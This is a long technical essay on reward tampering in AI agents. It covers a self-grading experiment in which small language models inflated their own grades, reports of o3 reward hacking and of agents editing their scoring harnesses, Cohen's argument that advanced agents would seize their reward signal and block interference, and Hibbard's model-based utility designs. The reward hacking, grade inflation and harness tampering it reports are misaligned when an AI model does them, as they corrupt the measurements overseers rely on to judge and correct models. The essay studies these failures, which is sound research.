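To apply the lemma to a language model, Africa and Ting treat each action as a pair $(y, g)$, where $y$ is the model's answer and $g$ is the grade it gives itself, from 0 to 1. Actions in the delusion-box world had the same two-part structure. Here the reward is $g$, so a model that writes nonsense and grades it 1 gets the full reward.

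### The self-grading experiment

The experiment used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have about eight and seven billion parameters. Each model trained on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The summaries received an external score from ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary. Training ran for 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

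| Condition | What the model writes | What it receives as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | The external score |
| Honest | An answer and a grade | The external score |
| Selfgrade | An answer and a grade | Its own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade affected the reward, so any difference in grading should come from that effect.

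On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score, which the paper calls accuracy, stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and linking the grade to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37.

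The 0.37 figure combines two effects, because inflation grows both when grades rise and when accuracy falls. If the Honest models summarised about as accurately as the Control models (0.20), their average grade was roughly 0.75. The Selfgrade models would then have raised their grades by about 0.2 and lost about 0.15 in accuracy.

The training method, REINFORCE, helps explain how the work could suffer. It compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards. If the reward is higher, it makes everything the model just wrote more likely, including the answer and the grade. Suppose the average is 0.6 and the model gives its own poor summary a 0.9. Training then reinforces the poor summary along with the generous grade. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, the average is too, and training has almost no signal left.

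Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work on an ambiguous task such as summarisation has a lower expected reward, so a guaranteed top grade becomes more attractive earlier in training. A simpler possibility is that the models had less room to inflate their grades on film reviews, rather than that they tampered less. Inflation can never exceed 1 minus the accuracy, so a model that classified 80% of reviews correctly and always graded itself 1 would show inflation of only 0.20.

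In the Selfgrade condition, the only reward was the model's own grade, so Mistral was not rewarded for correct answers. It inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that a capable model may treat the task and the tampering as two sources of reward that add up. But Mistral may have kept an ability it already had.

The models in this experiment were small even for 2025. To tamper with their grades, they only had to write a number, without finding a weakness, planning several steps or hiding anything. A larger model might resist this kind of training more, or it might inflate its grades less obviously.

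The fix is to take the reward from a source the model can't write to. This removed the extra inflation, but the models remained overconfident about their summaries. The fix also requires a good external score, and ROUGE only approximates quality. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, because it has learned that people use them to decide what to deploy.

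### Agents that alter their own measurements

Language models now often work as agents that run programs and edit files, and they may have access to the tests that score them. In an early experiment on this, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of increasingly serious ways to game a task. Some of the models then edited the code that computed their own reward, though in well under 1% of trials.

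Later models exploited their scoring without any such preparation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on two sets of software and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 exploited flaws in how the tasks were scored, which METR calls "reward hacking", in 0.7% of runs on the first set, HCAST, and about 30% on the second, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function. Those tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

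Some agents can also change the system that measures them. A harness is the program that runs a language model, gives it tools and records its results. Self-improving agents rewrite their own harness, test the new version and keep it if it scores well. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a mostly harmless update in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score.

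A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, audited the published records of five systems. It flagged at least one case of tampering in 18.3% of iterations for AFlow, 29.6% for ScientistOne, 63.1% for DGM, 73.6% for HyperAgents and 84.6% for ADAS. ScientistOne doesn't rewrite its own harness, but its agents can edit the workspace they are tested in. In HyperAgents and DGM, some changes from the first ten iterations remained 80 to 100 iterations later. The final best agents inherited an average of 5.2 flagged changes in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM.

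Wang and colleagues count several kinds of broken obligation in these percentages, including incomplete records and results credited to the wrong source, so the percentages are not rates of faked scores. In a test with planted edits, the auditor found 74.9% of the tampering but also wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits of that kind and the errors were independent, the auditor would flag at least one of them 48% of the time. The harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering, so the error rate on ordinary edits is probably lower. Still, the persistence of early changes is more informative than the exact percentages.

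That persistence doesn't require any model to have a goal about its score. The loop keeps any edit that raises the recorded result, whether or not the edit is a real improvement. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave the model's intentions out of their definition of tampering. An audit of this kind can therefore show that a measurement no longer measures what it was meant to measure, but it can't show what the agent was aiming at.

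### The case that advanced agents will seize their reward

Cohen and colleagues expect advanced agents to intervene in their own reward. Michael Cohen explains the argument step by step in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a computer passes the number in the image to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the example sets aside the problem of specifying what people want.

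The agent now has to work out where its reward comes from. In the model Cohen calls distal, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. These numbers have always matched, so both models fit the agent's past equally well. But the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The agent's best plan is then to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

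The argument depends on five assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
5. Some available course of action would actually give it control over its reward.

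Cohen doesn't think these assumptions always hold. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates a chess game. The program would not test the second hypothesis, so the third assumption fails. But for an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras to do its job, the proximal hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than the distal one.

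Covering the camera now and then during training, and pressing a button that tells the agent to disregard the reward, may not solve the problem. The agent can adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees *unless the button is pressed*, which also fits the new data. Cohen thinks enough complications of this kind might make the proximal model too implausible for the agent to consider, and would like people to study this.

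*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) restates the conclusion for optimal policies. Reinforcement learning theory places the source of reward outside the agent's environment, but a real agent shares the world with the computer that stores its reward. Under the assumptions of Cohen and colleagues, the policy with the highest long-term reward therefore involves tampering with the reward. Like the self-grading lemma, this claim is about the optimal policy, which a trained agent might not follow.

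### The case that reward only shapes the agent

Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training is unlikely to produce an agent that mainly pursues reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE, which Africa and Ting later used.

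Turner argues that reward in such methods makes the computations behind recent actions more likely to run again in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the button strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it has learned another fact about the world, but nothing in its training has made it act to get the button pressed.

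Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their aim.

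Turner also expects a robot that aims to clear rubbish to avoid the button. Like the realistic chess agent that left its utility function alone, the robot would judge the change bad by its present goal. This reasoning protects a goal only once the agent has it. If the robot happened to press the button early in training, it would become more likely to press it again, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences.

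In the self-grading experiment, by contrast, the models controlled their own reward from the first round. A high grade produced a high reward, and the update made high grades more common. The models didn't need any concept of reward for this, so their behaviour fits Turner's account as well as it fits the lemma.

Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that real trained agents become like it. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy require the learner to explore everything, including actions that would destroy it or turn it into an addict, and real agents don't do that. Turner also acknowledged not having analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. This is now the most important case, and it is harder for Turner's argument to handle because a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before it receives its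 first reward. It may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training can reinforce.

### How much of the dispute is about words

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen responded to Turner's essay and said that part of the disagreement is terminological. Cohen would say a chess program believes that reward comes from winning, while someone else would say it just wants to win, and both mean the same thing. Cohen's main point is that an agent facing new tasks has to learn from its observations what counts as success. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, the agent must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward.

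This answer is convincing for an agent that keeps learning its goal after deployment, but weaker for one whose goal was fixed during training. *Two notions of a goal* separates the success metric that shapes an agent from the target state that the agent acts to bring about. After training ends, the metric no longer shapes the agent, but the agent still pursues its targets. For example, reward could be the metric used to train a cleaning robot without ever being the robot's target.

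Cohen also doubts that evolution is a good guide. Evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, which would let a person have many descendants with little effort. A training algorithm with a model of the world could generate imaginary situations in which doing the task and getting the reward require different actions, and favour policies that choose the reward. This is a good reply to Turner's comparison with evolution, but it applies only to training that generates such situations and scores them by reward.

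### Why behaviour in training cannot settle it

Both sides predict an agent that gets a lot of reward in training. Let $D$ be a record of everything the agent did there. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing $D$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{reward goal} \mid D)}{P(\text{task goal} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{reward goal})}{P(D \mid \text{task goal})} \times \frac{P(\text{reward goal})}{P(\text{task goal})}$$

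If the task and the reward always go together in training, both goals lead to the same actions, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds never change, however long the record is. Cohen's agent similarly couldn't tell whether its reward depended on the number on the box or the number the camera saw, and an outside observer can't tell from the agent's actions which goal it has.

The true goal may also be neither of the two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that received reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

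Even tampering during training doesn't show whether a model pursues reward or has only picked up a habit. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's grade was its reward, so the experiment could not distinguish the two. One test would be to stop training, convince the model that only low grades now earn reward, and ask for another summary.

| What training produced | Grade during training | Grade once the model believes low grades earn reward |
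|---|---|---|
| A habit of writing high numbers | High | High |
| A goal of getting reward | High | Low |
| A goal of looking competent to readers | High | High |

Africa and Ting did not run this test. It would identify a reward-seeking model, but it would not distinguish the habit from the wish to look competent. The test works only if the model believes what it is told, and a capable model may suspect that the new rule is part of an evaluation.

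OpenAI found that during capabilities-focused training, o3 and newer models reasoned more and more about how a task was graded, rewarded or overseen. It calls this reasoning "metagaming" and saw it increase in games and tests of ability as well as in tests of alignment. Such reasoning is not tampering, and in a reply under *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the researchers point out that the rate of successful reward hacking they observed in training stayed very low over the same period. But a model that thinks about its grader can behave differently when it isn't being graded, so its behaviour in training is a poorer guide to its goal.

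A model can also get high reward without thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* gives the extreme example of a look-up table that stores a good action for every training environment. But it adds that researchers have seen explicit reward-seeking reasoning emerge without anyone training for it. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions as training went on. This result is evidence that a model can come to act on reward, but it doesn't establish that reward is the model's main goal, since the model may have learned that such hints reliably indicate what people want.

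Researchers have to create a conflict that training never contained to separate these possibilities. Højmark and colleagues do this by training a model further on made-up documents that instill contrasting beliefs. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* gives an example in which the company's leadership prefers single quotation marks and the automatic grader prefers double ones. The choice has no moral weight, so the marks the model uses indicate whose preference it follows. Researchers could instead insert the belief into the model's written reasoning, which takes fewer resources but would miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

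According to a comment under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, leaned towards the grader in this kind of test before any special training. The researchers also trained versions of the model to favour a particular party, to check that the method could detect a known preference. Training the model to favour the user shifted results in the right direction on all four main evaluations, but less clearly on broader coding tasks.

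A model that sides with the grader might value reward for its own sake, or it might seek reward as a means, for instance because high scores make further training less likely to change its other goals. Researchers would normally try to tell these apart by asking the model questions designed to test its honesty. A comment under *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that almost any question about reward led one model to reason at length about what the questioners wanted it to think, and what they wanted it to think they wanted. The resulting text could support nearly any interpretation.

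## Hibbard's agent: utility computed from a learned model

The delusion box and the self-awarded grade both work because the agent can write directly to the quantity its goal is defined over. In response to Ring and Orseau, Hibbard defined the goal over a variable in the world model that the agent builds from experience. The agent can still overwrite what it sees, but that doesn't by itself change what it believes. Hibbard compares this to watching a film. Hibbard sees and hears things that aren't happening, but they update only a model of a make-believe world, not Hibbard's beliefs about the real dogs in the kitchen.

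### From history to model to utility

The agent first looks for a model. Each candidate is a program that may include some randomness, and the agent picks the one that best combines fit with brevity:

$$q = \arg\max_{q'} P(h \mid q')\, 2^{-|q'|}$$

$P(h \mid q')$ is the probability that program $q'$ would produce the observations in history $h$, given the agent's actions, and $|q'|$ is the program's length in bits. Suppose one program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. A program that tosses a fair coin gives them a probability of 0.125, so the agent chooses the coin program if it is at least one bit shorter. After 100 observations, 80 of them ones, the agent chooses the first program even if it is up to 27 bits longer. Hibbard's agent keeps only the best program, whereas AIXI keeps every program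 that still fits its history.

The agent then computes its utility from the model's internal states, which it never observes. If $z$ is one possible history of those states, the utility of $h$ is an average over all of them:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

For example, suppose that under the model, silence from the kitchen means a 90% chance that the dogs are content. If their contentment is worth 1, the utility is 0.9.

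The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so the designer can't name the variable in the learned model that the function should use. This isn't a problem for a chess program, because the designer knows the whole environment and can supply the model too. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based goal is impossible. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes, because the designer can write a description, perhaps with photographs and recordings, and the agent can search its learned model for something that fits. One of Hibbard's examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. Hibbard doesn't work out how the agent would do the matching, and relies on existing research into recognising people and objects.

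Until some step $M$, the agent follows a training utility function that makes it learn about its environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function could be used for this. After step $M$, the agent switches to the goal it was built for. No known algorithm finds the best program, so in practice the agent would have to use a good one.

### Guessing a hidden bit

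Hibbard's first example is a world with three hidden bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step they change as follows:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. With probability 0.01 at each step, the new value of $s$ flips. Without flips, the world runs through seven configurations and starts again:

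| Step | $s$ | $r$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An eighth configuration, with all three bits at 0, repeats itself until a flip ends it.

The agent has two observations, $o$ and $p$, and four action bits, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. When $b$ is 0, $o$ shows the true value of $s$ and $p$ shows the true value of $v$. When $b$ is 1, $o$ shows $c$ and $p$ shows $d$, which the agent chooses. The bits $b$, $c$ and $d$ make up the delusion box, and $a$ is a guess. None of the action bits affects $s$, $r$ or $v$.

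During training the agent can work out that the world has hidden parts. Two observed bits have only four combinations, too few to track a cycle of seven. And when the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached if the box had stayed off, so some hidden state must have kept advancing. This takes at least three hidden bits. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidates of the simplest possible form, and only the true rule reproduced the cycle. It came up twice because swapping the inputs of $\oplus$ makes no difference. Hibbard claims only that the agent is very likely to learn this model, since a run of flips that happened to coincide with one of the agent's own actions could mislead it.

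The designer's description specifies the environment variable that neither $o$ nor $p$ shows, and only $r$ in the learned model fits that description. From step $M$ on, the agent gets a utility of 1 when $a_t = r_t$ and 0 otherwise.

The agent has to observe its environment to guess $r$. A single observation isn't enough, because the observations at steps 1 and 4 look the same, although $r$ is 0 at one and 1 at the other. But $r$ always equals the previous value of $s$, so the agent can repeat the last $o$ it saw. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* puts the accuracy of an honest observer at 0.99. Under the equations, however, the guess is right every time, because the agent has already seen any flip by the time $r$ copies $s$.

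If the agent uses the box for one step, it misses one value of $s$ and has to predict it. The prediction fails if $s$ flipped, so the expected utility of the next guess falls from 1 to 0.99. A longer stay costs more. Over time, four out of every seven possible flips affect the bit that the agent is trying to predict, and the prediction fails if an odd number of these occurred. With $m$ such chances for a flip, the guess is right with probability

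$$\frac{1 + 0.98^m}{2}$$

This is about 0.96 after seven steps in the box, 0.72 after 70, and practically 0.5 after 700. Using the box brings no compensating gain, because the utility depends on neither $o$ nor $p$, so the agent leaves $b$ at 0. If its goal had been to see a 1 in $o$, observing without the box would have met that goal in four steps out of seven while the cycle ran, and using the box would have met it in every step.

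The result depends on the history including the agent's actions. The agent knows that it set $b$ to 1, so it can predict that the bits it will then see contain no information about $s$ and $v$. A utility function that ignores actions, like those of Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents, could not take this into account.

### A variable the agent can see

In the second example, the agent's goal concerns a bit it does observe. The world again has three bits, but $r$ and $v$ now act as a clock that counts to four. On one step in four, $s$ takes a new random value, and on the other three it stays the same. The agent's only observation, $o$, shows $s$ unless the agent overwrites $o$. The agent scores 1 when its guess at one step equals $s$ at the next.

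An honest observer can be sure of $s$ on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average score is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

An agent that stays in the box is guessing blindly and scores 0.5. It does better to keep watching.

The matching matters more here than it did in the first example. Hibbard's agent matches the description "the environment variable that is observed" to $s$. It can tell $s$ from $o$ because the old value comes back after the agent has overwritten $o$ for a step or two. If it had matched the description to $o$ instead, it could make any guess, write the same bit into the box at the next step, and score 1.0 forever. The two versions of the agent could have the same accurate model of the world, including the box, and differ only in which variable the goal refers to.

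### Why the agent keeps its utility function

Moving the goal into the model would achieve little if the agent could then swap the goal for an easier one. Hibbard therefore lets each policy choose two things at every step, an action and the policy that will take over next. A new policy could pursue a different utility function. The agent values its options by the function it has now:

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad \text{where } \pi(h) = \langle a', \pi' \rangle$$

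Hibbard proves that the best policy always chooses itself as its successor. A strictly better replacement would have to pick, at some later point, a better combination of action and next policy than the original would have. By definition, the original picks the best available combination at every point, so no such replacement exists.

The proof has three assumptions. The discount factor $\gamma$ is constant. The environment cannot read or write the agent's program, which rules out the kind of world in which Ring and Orseau's agents could die. And the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better.

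The last assumption, the rule about ties, matters more than it may seem to. In their paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The result holds even for what they call an ignorant agent, which plans as if changes to itself would not affect its later actions. Such an agent values keeping its program and wrecking it equally, so its optimal policies include both harmless and ruinous ones. Their own theorem is about the realistic agent, which does foresee those effects. It needs no rule about ties because it covers every optimal policy, though only along the path the agent actually follows.

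Neither result depends on where the goal is defined, so an agent could keep its utility function and still use the delusion box. The self-modification result closes a loophole in Hibbard's proposal, but the argument that the agent will avoid the box has to rest on the model.

It also creates a difficulty for an agent that is still learning. Hibbard would like a mature agent to keep improving its model, perhaps by alternating between its real goal and the training one. But Everitt and colleagues warn that exploring usually lowers expected utility, so an agent that protects its present goal may modify itself to stop exploring. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes to separate learning from acting. A first agent watches people interact with many assistants, each of which talks to only one person, and its only action is to report a model. It can't gain by distorting the report, because its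 score depends on a history that is already over. A second agent then acts on a utility function computed from the model. Hibbard considers a later design in the book, in which agents model themselves, better and more general.

### Two reasons to leave the box alone

Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two examples but says they don't prove it for a broad class of agents. Hibbard's general explanation is that an agent with a model-based goal must keep observing, because it has to sharpen its estimates of the hidden variables to maximise its utility. This fits both examples, but both reward the agent for guessing correctly, and most goals don't. For example, a person who wants the dogs to be content doesn't achieve that by becoming sure whether they are.

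Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.7 that the dogs are content. It can check with a camera that is right 90% of the time, or it can cover the lens with a picture of happy dogs. The table gives its expected utility under three goals.

| What the agent gets paid for | Honest camera | Picture over the lens |
|---|---|---|
| An image of content dogs | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Its later probability that the dogs are content | 0.70 | 0.70 |
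| Calling the vet if, and only if, the dogs are unwell | 0.90 | 0.70 |

In the top row the agent covers the lens, as any agent with an observation goal would. In the bottom row it leaves the camera alone because the camera helps it decide whether to call. With the picture over the lens, its best choice is not to call, which is right 70% of the time, whereas following what the uncovered camera shows is right 90% of the time.

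This is Hibbard's reason, and it is an instance of a general result. The philosopher Brian Skyrms explains why a decision made after seeing free evidence is never worth less, on average, than one made without it. If $g(k,j)$ is the contribution of act $j$ when the evidence is $k$, then

$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each piece of evidence, while on the right it has to pick one act for all of them. In the dog example, the left side is $0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90$ and the right side is 0.70.

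The middle row is different. The picture gains the agent nothing, but the honest camera gains it nothing either. If the camera is honest, it shows content dogs with probability 0.66, and the agent's belief then rises to about 0.955. With probability 0.34 it shows unwell dogs, and the belief drops to about 0.206. The average is

$$0.66 \times 0.955 + 0.34 \times 0.206 = 0.70$$

which is where the agent started. If it covers the lens, it knows that it would see happy dogs whatever their condition, and its belief doesn't move at all. The equality between present and expected later probability thus removes the motive for using the box without supplying a motive for avoiding it.

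Hibbard's agent needs this second reason as well. Its formula scores a future history by the probabilities the agent will hold *after* that history, which makes its goal, strictly speaking, a goal over later beliefs. For a utility that depends only on the hidden states, averaging over the possible histories gives

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_z P(z \mid h, \pi)\, u(z) = \sum_z P(z \mid \pi)\, u(z)$$

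The observations no longer appear, leaving only the value that the present model assigns to the plan. As long as the equality holds, the agent behaves as if its goal were defined over the state of the world it currently predicts.

The agent's information-based reason to avoid the box can also disappear. In a world without random flips, an agent that knows the model and the current state can predict everything from then on, and Hibbard acknowledges that its utility function would no longer place a higher value on observation. Such an agent is indifferent to the box. Hibbard replies in the book that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever be able to predict everything. This is a weak defence, since the strength of the motive depends on how much there is left to learn. In the first example, spending one step in the box lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.01. If flips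 happened once in a million steps, the loss would be 0.000001, and the agent would stop observing for a step if doing so saved even a little energy.

The motive also depends on the fake observations replacing ones the agent needs. Everitt and colleagues note in their work on reward tampering that the motive disappears when the reward function and the agent use different sensors, since the agent can then tamper with the reward function's sensors and leave its own intact. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker could similarly fake its reward and still see everything else.

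### When an agent can expect its beliefs to move

The equality follows in a few steps from Bayes' rule. For any hypothesis $\theta$ and possible evidence $y$,

$$\sum_y P(\theta \mid y)\, P(y) = \sum_y P(\theta)\, P(y \mid \theta) = P(\theta)$$

because the probabilities of all possible evidence add up to 1. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the law with witch trials in which the accusers took it as proof of guilt if the woman fled, and also if she stayed. If both outcomes really made guilt more likely, the accusers should have been more confident before they looked.

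An agent can still think its confidence will probably rise. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, work through a case with two hypotheses about a repeated trial. Under one, the chance of success is fixed at one half, and under the other, it could be anything from 0 to 1. After five successes in a row, an analyst who began with even odds gives the second hypothesis a probability of 0.84. The next trial has about a 0.80 chance of success, which would raise that probability to 0.90, and about a 0.20 chance of failure, which would lower it to 0.60. Weighted by their chances, the gain and the loss cancel exactly, so the expected probability stays at 0.84.

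The cancellation requires the agent to use the same probabilities to predict its evidence and to interpret it. The chess agent in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, which lost on purpose with a rigged sensor, broke this rule. It took the rigging into account when it predicted its reward, but treated the sensor as honest when it learned from the reward. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change one's belief about whether there is milk, though seeing some should, and the agent's mistake is like looking with a picture of milk held in front of one's eyes. If the dog-watching agent made the same mistake with its own picture, its belief would be certain to rise from 0.70 to 0.955.

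Hibbard's agent avoids this mistake because its model includes the box, and it uses the same model to predict its observations and to interpret them. It loses this protection if the model changes between the prediction and the interpretation. *Information Validates the Prior*, an economics article, considers two people, Anne and Bob, who start with different beliefs. It proves that, under certain conditions, Anne expects better information to bring Bob's estimate closer to hers. Anne can therefore predict which way Bob's beliefs will move, but not which way her own will.

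The same problem can arise between an agent and its later self. Suppose the agent assigns a 0.7 probability to the dogs being content, but its utility is the probability that a later version of itself will assign, and that version starts at 0.9. The agent expects an uncovered camera to lower the later version's probability to 0.82 on average, while a picture over the lens would leave it at 0.9. The agent therefore has a reason to cover the lens. If the later version started at 0.4, the agent would expect the uncovered camera to raise that probability to 0.59 on average, and would have a reason to leave the camera alone. Changes to the predictive model can thus bring back the incentive to tamper with observations that a model-based goal was supposed to remove.

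Real systems may not update by Bayes' rule in the first place. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this on language models as they reasoned about forecasts, contested moral and political questions, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model rated the belief expressed at the beginning and at the end of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted a line:

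$$\text{change in belief} = \beta_1 \times \text{initial belief} + \beta_0$$

For a Bayesian reasoner, $\beta_1$ should be zero. They found violations across models, subjects and prompts. Most were of a kind they call entrenchment, in which a model moves further towards what it already believed. With a slope of 0.1, for example, a belief that began 0.4 higher than another would also rise by 0.04 more on average. Where the right answers were available, more entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy.

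One model inferred these beliefs from another model's text, and they may not match whatever the second model uses internally to choose its words. The finding still matters for computing a goal from such beliefs, because an agent scored on the confidence of an entrenched reasoner could improve its score by thinking for longer, without tampering with anything. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same condition to the series of answers a language model generates, and treats it as a requirement for inferring a stable belief from them.

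### What the description picks out

In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter give Hibbard's argument a simple general form. They divide the state of the world into an inner state $\check{s}$, such as the position on a chessboard, and the setting of the agent's sensor. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, the value of an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\, u(\check{s})$$

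where $B$ is the agent's belief about what the action will lead to. The sensor setting has dropped out, so the agent has no incentive to change it. If changing the setting can alter the utility by at most $\epsilon$, the value stays within $\epsilon$ of this formula. (Hibbard told them that model-based utility functions differ in spirit from these, though Everitt and Hutter think a similar argument covers both.) In this setting the agent acts only once, so it has no later decision that better information could improve. The theorem takes away the reason for using the box and adds none for avoiding it, like the middle row of the dog table.

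The condition on the utility function is essential because an accurate model of the world will include the sensor. Everitt and Hutter give the counterexample of a utility function that returns whatever reward the sensor reports. This function is defined over the state of the world, as Hibbard recommends, but it gives its highest score to a state in which someone has jammed the sensor at 1. The second example, with its choice between $s$ and $o$, has the same weakness.

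Hibbard admits that a description can also fit several things at once, or none. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps exploring for something that does. If several things fit, the outcome depends on which one it settles on. Cohen's agent had the same problem when it couldn't tell whether its reward depended on the magic box or on the camera. As a remedy, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result predicted by any model it takes seriously. Suppose one model ties the reward to a number entered at a keyboard, and another ties it to the operators' satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard would leave the operators dissatisfied, so the plan scores badly. This works only if the agent gives the satisfaction model enough weight to keep considering it.

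Even a unique match leaves a gap. Hibbard writes the model's variables with an accent, and the utility function in the first example refers to $r'$, the model's copy, rather than to $r$. The copy agrees with the original in that example, but the observations don't guarantee it. Imagine a second world that contains the opposite bit, $R = 1 - r$, in place of $r$. Its rules are slightly longer:

$$R_t = 1 - s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = 1 - R_{t-1}, \qquad s_t = (1 - R_{t-1}) \oplus v_{t-1}$$

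The bits $s$ and $v$ go through the same sequence as before, with the same chance of a flip. The agent therefore receives the same observations and, because it prefers the shorter program, learns the same model. It guesses $r'$ correctly at every step and computes a utility of 1. If the hidden bit represents whether a lamp in a locked room is on, and the designer wanted the agent to report this, the agent's answer is wrong every time.

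In the 2013 note, Hibbard concedes that the approach requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair reply for errors that lead to false predictions, because the agent can learn that its model is wrong when the pistol fires, provided it survives. But the agent in the second world makes no false predictions about anything it can observe, so more experience would only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

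## The gridworld with fake diamonds: reward computed from the agent's beliefs

Hibbard's agent applies a utility function to its own model, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a separate reward function computes the reward at each step. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues ask what that function should take as its input and use a small grid to show how the choice matters.

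### Fake diamonds on the lens

The agent moves one tile at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function receives the same view. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area.

Two tiles change the agent's view without changing the world. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to part of the view, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent goes. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear.

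The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Suppose the reward is 1 per visible diamond per step, and the grid contains one real diamond. The agent then gets at most 1 per step with the real diamond, and 4 per step with the fakes if the goal area fills its view. If setup takes 2 steps with the real diamond and 10 with the fakes, the fakes yield more total reward in any episode of 13 steps or longer.

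### What counts as tampering

A reward function depends on some relationship between its input and the features of the world that matter for the task. Everitt and colleagues write this as

$$o_t = O(s_t; \theta_t)$$

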